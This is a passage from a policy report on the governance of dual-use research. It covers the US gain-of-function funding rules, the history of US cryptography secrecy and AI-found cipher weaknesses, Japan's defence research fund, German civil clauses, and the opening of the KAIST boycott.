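A virologist who answers "no" on the initial attestation avoids nearly all of this. NIH reviews her attestation along with the proposal. The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations but doesn't have to, so it could check very few. It would also have to work from documents, because the policy doesn't explicitly allow it to enter laboratories. Outsiders will be able to follow its work more easily than the HHS panel's, because it must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations.

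She has a reason to be careful, because a false "no" or a failure to report a prohibited result can lead to the loss of funding and the ban of up to five years, for the university as well as for her. The government has also made compliance a condition that affects payment under the False Claims Act, which lets employees sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A colleague who knows an attestation is false would therefore have a financial reason to come forward, which nobody at Texas A&M had when the university kept its laboratory infections quiet.

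The threat could also make universities too cautious. A compliance office can't be sure how an agency will later interpret the definitions, so it may mark doubtful projects as "potential". If many universities do so, the review body will spend its 90 days on routine work.

The ban applies only to federal money. Universities that receive it must report privately funded gain-of-function work, but the policy does not forbid that work. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop such research everywhere.

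### Foreign partners

The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in a "country of concern", and for research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The 2024 policy banned funding in such countries only for category 1 and category 2 research, but the new ban covers all life-science research, whatever the risk. A harmless study of migrating birds could lose its federal funding if part of the work took place in a listed country.

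The rule depends on where the research happens. It does not by itself bar a doctoral student who comes from a country of concern and works in a laboratory in Ohio, although other research security rules may affect that student. The university must name the key people on a project, including foreign collaborators, and update the list if it changes.

The policy names no countries. The Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of state, agriculture and health have 120 days to publish a list of entities of concern and must update it at least once a year. The 2024 policy listed North Korea, Iran, Russia, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. Wain-Hobson noticed the missing definition but thought that anyone who didn't understand what was "of concern" was already well behind.

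The funding agency can support work in other countries if it judges that local oversight meets American standards. It decides case by case, with advice from the State Department where appropriate. According to Cobb's summary for a federation of biology societies, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the head of the agency makes the decision. If Erasmus MC applied today, it would have to satisfy NIH about the Dutch oversight system as well as its own laboratory, and the Dutch government could still require an export licence for the results.

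### Computational research

Researchers can now do part of this work on computers alone. The ban does not cover purely computational research, such as building software or using it to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The policy applies if a researcher then proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory and the agent would meet one of the definitions. In 2023 the NSABB had recommended leaving computational studies out of oversight, according to UNC Charlotte's guide.

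There is good reason to draw the line there, since a design may not work and a computer file can't infect a technician. A rule for every model of a viral protein would also cover much of modern biology. But the H5N1 dispute was about information, and the policy itself lists information hazards among a project's harmful consequences. A researcher could publish a dangerous design that someone else builds outside the federal funding system.

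Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines biology and AI. It also describes an open letter in which technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to require checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Screening orders would catch some dangerous designs when someone tries to have them made, whoever paid for the research. Wain-Hobson doubts that AI will be very good at designing dangerous viruses soon. In a *Nature* article that Homeland Security Newswire lists, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that dual-use policies account for AI while recognising the benefits of modifying viruses.

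### Missed and conflicting deadlines

The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their guidance, but a later section gives them 120 days for the same guidance, a period that ended on November 17, 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also gave mid-November as the policy's expected start. The federal review body was due by October 18.

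By early December 2026 no agency appeared to have published its guidance or announced the review body, though an agency could have done so with little publicity. Some preparation was visible in the National Science Foundation's draft grant rules, which replace the phrase "Dual Use Research of Concern" with "Dangerous Gain of Function", according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

Delay mostly hurts researchers. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies issue guidance and the review system is in place. A project that NIH stopped in the summer of 2025 could therefore have been idle for nearly a year and a half by December 2026, even if reviewers eventually find it harmless. Universities that receive federal life-science money must set up their committees, name their contact officials and begin annual training by mid-January 2027. They may have to write their procedures before they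 know how the agencies will interpret the definitions.

### Supporters and critics

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defends the policy by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue at all. He also argues that the whole biomedical research system must watch for risks, and that the government should hold researchers, universities and funders to account. The U.S. government says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one. Wain-Hobson approves of placing responsibility on lead researchers, and says the ban now covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

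His case rests on the view that those experiments had little benefit to set against their risks. Anthony Fauci, who then ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, wrote in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than from a laboratory, and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, replies that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began, that such experiments can't predict the next pandemic, and that the one that came was caused by a coronavirus. The first objection is strong, since a funder can hardly claim that benefits outweigh risks it never assessed. The last is weaker, because one pandemic from another family of viruses doesn't show that knowing more about H5N1 is useless, especially now that H5N1 has spread widely among birds and mammals.

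Critics of the policy worry more about the research it could stop by accident. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the country's response to infectious diseases. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training. Experts quoted in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) also fear that the country will be less ready for outbreaks. The policy states that it doesn't prohibit essential vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, and it instructs reviewers to weigh such benefits. But it creates no separate route for this work, so a vaccine researcher still depends on how reviewers apply the seven outcomes.

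Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, told reporters that agencies could carry out the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ. His objection is harder to dismiss as self-interested because he wants the policy to succeed. A strict reading could stop the flu drug study described above, while a loose one could let a project like those of 2011, with a few design changes, pass as merely "potential". The agencies' guidance and the review body's first decisions will determine which reading universities have to follow.

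## Academic cryptography and the limits of secrecy

The editors who received the bird flu papers in 2011 had no settled way to handle a manuscript that a government wanted to cut, though cryptographers had tried one thirty years earlier. Governments have guarded the making and breaking of codes since the Renaissance. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, did almost all of this work. In the mid-1970s, university researchers began publishing codes that the agency might not be able to break.

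### The letter of 1977

In older codes, the sender and receiver must agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford proposed giving each person two keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private one that decrypts it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do this, now known as RSA after their initials.

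RSA starts with two prime numbers. If they are 3 and 11, the public key consists of their product, 33, and an exponent, such as 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, then divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The 7 comes from the primes, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, but in 1977 nobody knew a practical way to do the same for the product of two primes with 100 digits each.

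The method can therefore be public, which worried the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that officials feared foreign governments would adopt codes the agency couldn't read, notice weaknesses in their existing ones, or learn something that would help them break American codes. Coding machines stayed in service for decades, and new theory could make them obsolete sooner. But businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could leave the country less secure.

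In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium that included several papers on cryptography. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the presentations might expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The government treated cryptography with defence uses as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also describes the warning as unofficial.

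The IEEE went ahead with the symposium, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the work legally.

The warning caused a longer delay at MIT. Martin Gardner had described RSA in *Scientific American* that August, and thousands of readers asked for the full paper, which MIT offered to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. MIT stopped circulating the paper while its lawyers studied export law, then sent out the copies some months later. The delay kept little secret, since Gardner had already explained the method to readers around the world.

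### The secrecy order on George Davida

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office didn't tell him why it had issued the order, how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

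Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Newspapers reported the protests widely. The government withdrew the order on Davida's device in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler in October. Davida and his co-inventor David Wells received their patent in May 1980, according to MDWiki's *George Davida*.

The law allowed the government to act because the university had sent it a description of the device in a patent application. A professor who published a design without seeking a patent would not have faced such an order, so the system placed the greatest burden on inventors who applied for patents.

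### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Grants gave the NSA another way to influence university work. In 1977 the National Science Foundation agreed to send cryptography proposals to the agency for comment, but refused to accept objections without reasons. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of two projects, one by Adleman and one by Rivest, would seriously harm national security. He suggested that the two researchers ask the NSA for funding instead.

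The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any potentially classifiable results and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same clause in Rivest's grant as unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. The two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

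In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring every cryptography paper to go through prepublication review, an outside check for security risks. They rejected that idea, partly because they had no security clearances and couldn't judge for themselves how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

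Under their proposal, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, as far as it could without revealing secrets. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but authors and journals could ignore the outcome.

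Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. He argued that basic research is hard to separate from knowledge of actual code systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. He also feared that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that the government needed controls.

By 1982, Wallerstein reports, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme and raised concerns about two, which it settled with their authors. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so this was a considerable share of its output. The small number of objections suggests that most cryptography papers posed little danger. But authors chose whether to take part, so the figures can't show what the agency would have found in the papers it never saw.

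### Why voluntary review faded

The NSA's own officials worried that the scheme might let through a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough, and that having the agency and a journal review papers at the same time left too little time to stop one. They expected this risk to grow as private companies drew more people into the field.

Wallerstein identified three conditions that made the scheme workable: the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another; the NSA understood the subject as well as they did; and problem papers were rare. The first condition soon disappeared as cryptography spread to computer science departments and companies around the world. An American agency could ask to see a paper from Milwaukee but had little influence over one from Israel or Japan. Because participation was voluntary, the scheme could fade without anyone deciding to end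 it. A law article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the scheme had failed and called for legislation. Proposals to review AI papers under a treaty face the same difficulty in a much larger field.

A dispute in 1989 showed how little control the government still had over the publication of cryptographic research. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, had written a paper on new codes, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. The computer activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on the internet. *The New York Times* quoted Davida as saying that the agency had "bullied the academic community". In 1993 the government tried a different approach, described in a report by the computing society ACM (1994). The White House proposed a voluntary encryption system for telephones that would let the authorities decrypt calls, rather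 than trying to keep strong encryption out of public hands.

### From the Corson report to the fundamental research exclusion

Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, addressed a wider fear that the Soviet Union was exploiting open American science. It found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publication. According to a later National Academies summary, the report argued that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country.

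The panel did accept controls on a narrow range of unclassified work, but only if the field was moving quickly from basic science to application, had direct military uses, and could give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit. The United States and friendly countries with equally secure controls also had to be the only sources of the information, since restricting a paper makes little sense if a rival can get the same result elsewhere.

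President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of September 21, 1985, turned much of this thinking into policy. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results organisations usually restrict for commercial or security reasons. Its policy is to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at a university, the government must classify it. The government may restrict unclassified research of this kind only as statutes provide.

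This helps to explain why US officials could only recommend changes to the bird flu papers in 2011, since the research was unclassified. The directive also covers applied research, so an American virologist would not have faced the Dutch government's argument against Fouchier over his export licence.

Export control rules include what universities call the fundamental research exclusion. Under the Commerce Department's version, technology or software that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication falls outside the regulations if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a manuscript for its own confidential information or for patentable ideas, but can't have the power to block publication. The State Department's rules for military technology are narrower and protect fundamental research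 only at accredited universities in the United States.

The exclusion has several limits:

- It covers the results of research, not the equipment, materials or confidential data that go into it. A professor may publish a paper on a sensor but still need a licence to post the sensor abroad.
- A university can lose it by signing a contract that lets a sponsor veto publication or bar foreign researchers.
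- It gives no protection to classified work, or to help for people and organisations under sanctions.

Universities have a practical reason to refuse secrecy clauses. Accepting one can bring in a grant, but the university may then need a licence before showing the project's data to a foreign doctoral student, even on its own campus.

### The conviction of John Reece Roth

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to steer drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas that changes how air flows over a wing. The Air Force had hired a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, which passed part of the work to the university. The arrangement restricted foreign access to the technical data, but Roth let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with restricted material. In 2006 he travelled to China with project files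 and had a paper containing controlled data emailed to him through a Chinese colleague.

Sharing military technical data with a foreign student counts as an export even if both people are in the United States. The University of Tennessee's export control officer had warned Roth that the rules applied to the project. In September 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and illegal exports under the Arms Export Control Act, the law Meyer had cited in his letter to the IEEE. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

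Roth argued that the data would not be controlled until the project produced a working device, and that he hadn't known it was on the government's munitions list. An appeal court rejected both arguments in 2011. It held that prosecutors had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew which entry on the list applied. The exclusion did not cover his work, even though it took place in a university laboratory, because he was developing a weapon system under a contract that restricted the data.

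Few professors have faced a similar prosecution, so the case is a poor measure of the risk in ordinary university work. But it shows that the exclusion depends on a project's terms. A researcher who moves from an open grant to a company's defence contract may do similar experiments under different rules.

### Audits of foreign ties

Recent research security checks look at researchers' relationships as well as their results. The Department of War, as the Trump administration has called the Department of Defense since 2025, funds a large amount of fundamental research. In 2026 it audited the foreign ties of 30 universities, which led to more than 80 terminations.

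Under a policy it adopted in 2023, the department considers whether a project's senior researchers have joined foreign talent-recruitment programmes, taken money from a country of concern, or worked with organisations on government lists. The fundamental research exclusion formally remains, so an engineer can still publish without a licence, but the department can decline to fund her because of an old affiliation. These ties may reveal a real conflict of interest, though they are weak evidence of whether the research itself is dangerous. Universities that comply keep their access to defence money, but they may discourage harmless collaborations to be safe.

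Section 117 of the Higher Education Act also requires universities to tell the Department of Education twice a year about gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year from a single foreign source. The department began investigating individual universities in 2019 and said its pressure had led them to report $6.5 billion in previously undisclosed foreign money. In 2025 it opened new investigations into Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Michigan.

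Officials see late or missing reports as a sign that universities are hiding foreign influence, while universities complain that the rules are unclear and costly to follow. In March 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cut the reporting threshold to $50,000, and to zero for countries of concern. The American Council on Education opposed it. Lower thresholds would reveal more small payments, but they would also produce many more records for the department to check. A record of a gift also doesn't show whether the donor influenced any research.

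### When AI companies find the weaknesses

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found using its model Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, an experimental digital signature method. The other improved on earlier attacks against a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. Neither affected systems in use. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, HAWK's designers withdrew it from a US standards competition the next day.

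Anthropic handled its next results more cautiously. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the company shared findings on lattice cryptography privately with several cryptographers in November. Lattice methods are among the main replacements for RSA, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Anthropic published the most important papers on November 30 and said the results posed no practical threat to current systems.

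OpenAI and Anthropic had found other weaknesses, which they did not publish. On December 2 US security agencies urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to resist quantum computers. Newspapers then reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to continue, in close coordination with it. The Turkish news site Haberler, in *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, relayed an Axios report that Google had also received the request and that it was unclear which companies had complied.

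In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the results and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this to mean that their tests were continuing.

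### What changes when companies hold the findings

In 1980 the NSA had to persuade several dozen professors whose careers depended on publishing. In 2026 it could approach two or three companies, whose researchers do not need publications to get tenure. The companies also fund their own research, so there is no grant to which a review clause could be added and no university to object to one. The fundamental research exclusion offers little protection to results that a company keeps to itself, because the 1985 directive distinguishes fundamental from proprietary research.

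Secrecy is better justified in this case than it was in 1977. The NSA then wanted to keep foreign governments from adopting better codes, whereas the companies are delaying details of attacks while people replace vulnerable codes. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to new codes in the first half of 2027. But a delay can't protect encrypted messages that an adversary may already have recorded to read later.

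Secret results are much harder for outsiders to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) explains that anyone can test a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys, but a subtle improvement like the one on AES needs expert scrutiny. Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it worked. Outside specialists can't check the withheld findings this way. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has said that there is a new and valid discovery, but most organisations have to rely on such assurances when they decide how quickly to replace their systems.

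University cryptographers have taken on a different role as a result. In late November, 21 academic and industry researchers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose a weakness and whom to warn, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Professors reviewed a company's papers that month, a reversal of the 1980 scheme, in which a government agency reviewed theirs. The professors have less authority than the NSA had, because they depend on companies to share results. The group's members serve in a personal capacity, and several have ties to the cryptocurrency industry, which has a strong interest in the group's advice.

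One member, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. Failed attacks matter because people trust a code partly because capable attackers have been unable to break it. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the group asked for much the same information when it reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers. He also quotes the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who blamed Anthropic's weeks of secrecy over those papers for needless panic. Knodel puts more of the blame on people who speculated before the group published its assessment.

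The Corson panel's condition that no rival can get the information elsewhere is hard to meet here. Two companies found weaknesses separately and acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* that Chinese researchers have limited access to leading foreign models and can have their accounts suspended for asking security questions. In the article, Chen Libo, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues for constant testing with AI, and the newspaper reports calls for China to build its own top-tier models. Restrictions on American models may therefore delay some discoveries abroad, but they also give other countries a reason to develop the ability to make such discoveries independently.

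## Universities that refuse military research: Japan, Germany and South Korea

Some universities prefer not to take defence money. After the Second World War, Japan's scientists vowed never to do research for war, and dozens of German universities have adopted civil clauses, which are written commitments to research only for civilian or peaceful purposes. AI researchers abroad boycotted a leading South Korean university over a laboratory it had opened with an arms maker. These refusals depend on who is paying and what the work is for, whereas biosafety committees assess whether an experiment is dangerous. A university may therefore reject a project that is safe.

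### Japan's vows and the defence ministry's fund

The Science Council of Japan, founded in 1949, represents the country's researchers, who numbered about 840,000 in 2017 (The Japan Times, 2017). In 1950 it declared that scientists would never take part in research for war, out of remorse for their help with the war effort. It repeated the vow in 1967, this time against research for "military purposes", after it emerged that the US military had helped fund a conference of the Physical Society of Japan. The vows had only moral force, since the council could not stop a university from signing a contract.

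For decades few Japanese universities had to decide whether to do military research, because the defence ministry worked mainly with companies and its own laboratories. That changed in 2015, when the ministry opened a fund for basic research by outsiders, run by its new Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency. In *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み*, agency official 阿曽沼 (2015) explains that the line between civilian and defence technology had blurred and that the ministry wanted a way to bring in dual-use technology. The ministry's guide for applicants, *安全保障技術研究推進制度のご案内* (防衛省), excludes academic research whose only aim is to find the truth, and gives the fund's purpose as securing Japan's technological superiority over the long term.

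Japan's defence ministry made the terms of its research grants as close to those of ordinary academic funding as it could. According to *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021), researchers may publish their results, the ministry gives them no secret information and will not classify their findings, and its programme officers do not intervene in the research. The largest grants run to ¥2 billion over five years.

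The council was not reassured, especially as the fund's budget grew from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥600 million in the second and ¥11 billion in the third (Japan Times, 2017). A council committee spent months on the question. Its members included Takashi Onishi, president of Toyohashi University of Technology, which had won one of the fund's first awards.

The result was the Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017), which reaffirmed both vows. The council objected that the fund explicitly aimed to produce results useful for defence equipment, and that agency officials, not outside experts, managed the projects once they had started. It also feared that researchers would be less free to publish and campuses less open to foreign students. It asked each university to set up a system for reviewing, on technical and ethical grounds, proposals that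 might be used for military security research, but it did not tell universities to refuse the money.

The two sides were partly describing different stages of a grant. Outside experts choose the winners, and agency staff then follow the projects. There were 40 of these experts in 2025, many of them retired professors. A programme officer can keep every promise in the grant's terms and still influence a researcher who hopes for another grant.

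Kansai University ruled out applications in December 2016 and Hosei University in January 2017, both before the statement. In 2018, Kyoto University adopted a policy against military research, and Hokkaido University gave up a grant it already held to study how bubbles reduce the drag on ships. Others allow applications but monitor them. Nagoya University asks anyone who plans to join a bid to tell its research safety office about three weeks in advance, according to its notice for the *FY 2026 Program for the Promotion of Research on Security Technology*.

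### Did the 2017 statement keep universities away?

*Applications from Universities Triple for Defense Research Subsidy Program* (The Japan News, 2025) gives the usual account, that the statement drove universities away and the council's later change of position brought them back. The ministry publishes enough figures to test this account. The figures for 2015 to 2025 come from 防衛省's *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*, the ministry's overview of the fund, which counts technical colleges and shared research institutes as universities. "Other applicants" are companies and public research institutes.

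| Fiscal year | University applications | University awards | Applications from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 4 | 51 |
| 2016 | 23 | 5 | 21 |
| 2017 | 22 | 0 | 82 |
| 2018 | 12 | 3 | 61 |
| 2019 | 9 | 3 | 92 |
| 2020 | 9 | 2 | 111 |
| 2021 | 12 | 5 | 79 |
| 2022 | 11 | 1 | 91 |
| 2023 | 23 | 5 | 96 |
| 2024 | 44 | 8 | 159 |
| 2025 | 123 | 20 | 217 |
| 2026 | 291 | about 28 | 269 |

The university figure for 2026 comes from *軍民両用技術の研究盛んに* (2026), a column in the conservative newspaper 世界日報. The column also reports that universities received 60% of that year's awards. The totals of 560 applications and 47 awards come from *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, a Vietnamese news report in An ninh Thủ đô.

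The biggest early fall in university applications, from 58 to 23, came in 2016, a year before the statement. Moral objections don't explain this well, because applications from companies and public institutes also fell by about 60%. A more likely reason is that the fund was tiny in its first year, and only nine of the 109 applicants won anything.

In 2017 the budget grew eighteenfold and applications from everyone else nearly quadrupled, but universities submitted 22, one fewer than the year before. Univ Journal noted that none of them won. In each of the next five years universities submitted at most 12 applications, while other applicants submitted between 61 and 111. So something other than a shortage of money held universities back. The statement may well have done so, but so may the wider argument that produced it, including the earlier bans. The figures aren't enough to separate their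 effects.

The recovery began after July 2022, when the council told the government in a letter that it was unrealistic to divide technologies sharply into those with military uses and those without. It did not withdraw the 2017 statement. University applications doubled in 2023 and nearly doubled again in 2024. The fund's budget can't explain the rise, because it stayed between ¥9.5 billion and ¥11.4 billion from 2017 to 2025. The council's letter fits the timing, but so does Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Applications from other bodies also rose by two-thirds in 2024, although those bodies had never been bound by a vow against military research.

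In 2025 Japan's defence ministry began offering a subsidy that covers the full cost of a project the researchers have chosen themselves (防衛省, *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*, 2025). The researchers own the resulting patents, though they may have to license them to the state or to third parties it names. Until then, researchers had worked under contract on studies that the agency commissioned. The Japan News reported that some institutions had found the contract format difficult to accept.

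In fiscal 2025, 88 of the 123 university applications were for the new subsidy, according to the Defense Ministry's list of applicants and winners, *令和７年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 応募概要*. The other 35 were for the old contracts, down from 44 the year before, so the subsidy accounts for the whole increase. Of the 20 awards to universities, 16 were subsidies. Some of the 88 would presumably have applied for a contract if the subsidy had not existed, but many academics seem to have objected less to taking the ministry's money than to being its contractors.

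Universities' own finances probably matter as well. 世界日報 argues that a grant gives a university the money and track record it needs. Government support for the running costs of Japan's national universities has shrunk since the early 2000s, which makes any new grant attractive. But funding was already tight in 2018, when 12 universities applied, so it can't explain the timing on its own. Grants have also become harder to win, with universities receiving about one award for every ten applications in 2026, compared with one in four in 2018.

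### A new law for the council

In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the 105 scholars whom the Science Council of Japan had nominated as members, and he never properly explained why. The dispute led to demands for reform, and in June 2025 parliament passed a law that makes the council a corporation outside the government from October 2026.

The law formally gives the council more freedom. The council now chooses its own members, whose number rises from 210 to 250, and the prime minister no longer appoints them. But the prime minister does appoint its auditors and the outside experts who evaluate its work. Several former council presidents opposed the law because they feared the evaluators would steer a body part of whose job is to give the government unwelcome advice. During the debate, the minister in charge, Manabu Sakai, told a committee that the new rules would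 make it possible to dismiss members who repeatedly made ideological or partisan claims.

The law does not mention the defence fund, and universities never needed the council's permission to apply to it. Applications had also been rising for two years before the law passed. If the law has any effect, it will be on whether the council could issue another statement like the one in 2017.

Japan's government wants to do more than offer grants. In July 2026 it adopted a strategy to set up research bases outside campuses by fiscal 2030, with security measures against leaks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. A second plan, which the ministry intends to start funding in fiscal 2027, would put permanent defence research centres at universities and national institutes. 오 reports in *日, 대학·국립연구기관에 방위전문연구소 신설...AI·우주 기초연구 강화*, citing the newspaper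 Nikkei, that the ministry would provide laboratories and research posts and in principle allow results to be published. Professors can choose not to apply for a grant, but they would have less say over a centre their university has agreed to host.

Applicants for 2026 grants must now also complete the defence ministry's research security questionnaire (*研究セキュリティに関する質問票*), which refers to Japanese and American lists of suspect foreign organisations. The questionnaire resembles the US defence department's audits of foreign ties, and its definition of participants includes students. The council's 2017 worry about campuses open to foreigners therefore has some basis, although the ministry has kept its word on publication.

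### Civil clauses in Germany

The University of Bremen adopted the first German civil clause in 1986. Campaigners count more than 70 German universities and research institutions that now have one. Some clauses are a sentence in the university's constitution that commits it to peaceful purposes, and others are resolutions of the academic senate.

The University of Bremen has one of the firmer civil clauses. Its senate reaffirmed the clause in 2012, rejecting military applications and encouraging researchers to decline projects with defence-related aims. But YERUN's *Dual-Use in Focus* (2026), a collection of statements from a network of young European universities, describes the clause as a voluntary ethical guideline. The university reviews doubtful cases with ethics committees, and then the researcher decides.

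The clauses are soft partly because Germany's constitution protects the freedom of research, and many lawyers think a university can't forbid a professor to do a lawful project just because a defence ministry is paying. A clause can shape what the university does in its own name, such as the partnerships it signs and the chairs it lets companies endow. TU Darmstadt goes further by having researchers check their own projects against the clause, with a committee for doubtful cases. Hardly any university has an outside body review its contracts.

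A civil clause is hard to verify without a public register of contracts, because outsiders can't tell a university that refuses military work from one that does a little of it quietly. Many German institutions also have committees on security-relevant research, but these don't solve the problem, because they consider whether a project could do harm, regardless of who funds it. Outsiders have therefore had to rely on journalists. In 2013 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the US defence department had paid at least 22 German universities and research institutes more than $10 million since 2000. They found the payments in American spending records.

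State governments have acted both for and against civil clauses. North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to adopt peace commitments in 2014, and its next government dropped the requirement in 2019. Opinion shifted further against the clauses after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in March 2024 the federal research ministry questioned whether they were still appropriate.

In July 2024 the Bavarian state parliament passed a law to support the armed forces that bans civil clauses, the rules by which universities restrict their research to civilian use. The law also lets Germany and its NATO allies use research results for military purposes, and gives universities a duty to cooperate with the armed forces where national security requires it. The ban was partly symbolic, because no Bavarian state university was known to have a civil clause. The duty to cooperate could matter more, depending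 largely on how often the authorities invoke it.

In February 2025 about 200 people and organisations, among them the education union GEW and peace campaigners, challenged the law before the Bavarian Constitutional Court. They used a procedure that lets anyone contest a Bavarian law without showing that it has harmed them. Their main argument about universities was that the state can't protect the freedom of research by forbidding a university to decide what it will research.

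### The boycott of KAIST

On February 20, 2018, KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, opened a research centre for national defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The *Korea Times* reported that the partners were joining a global race to develop autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

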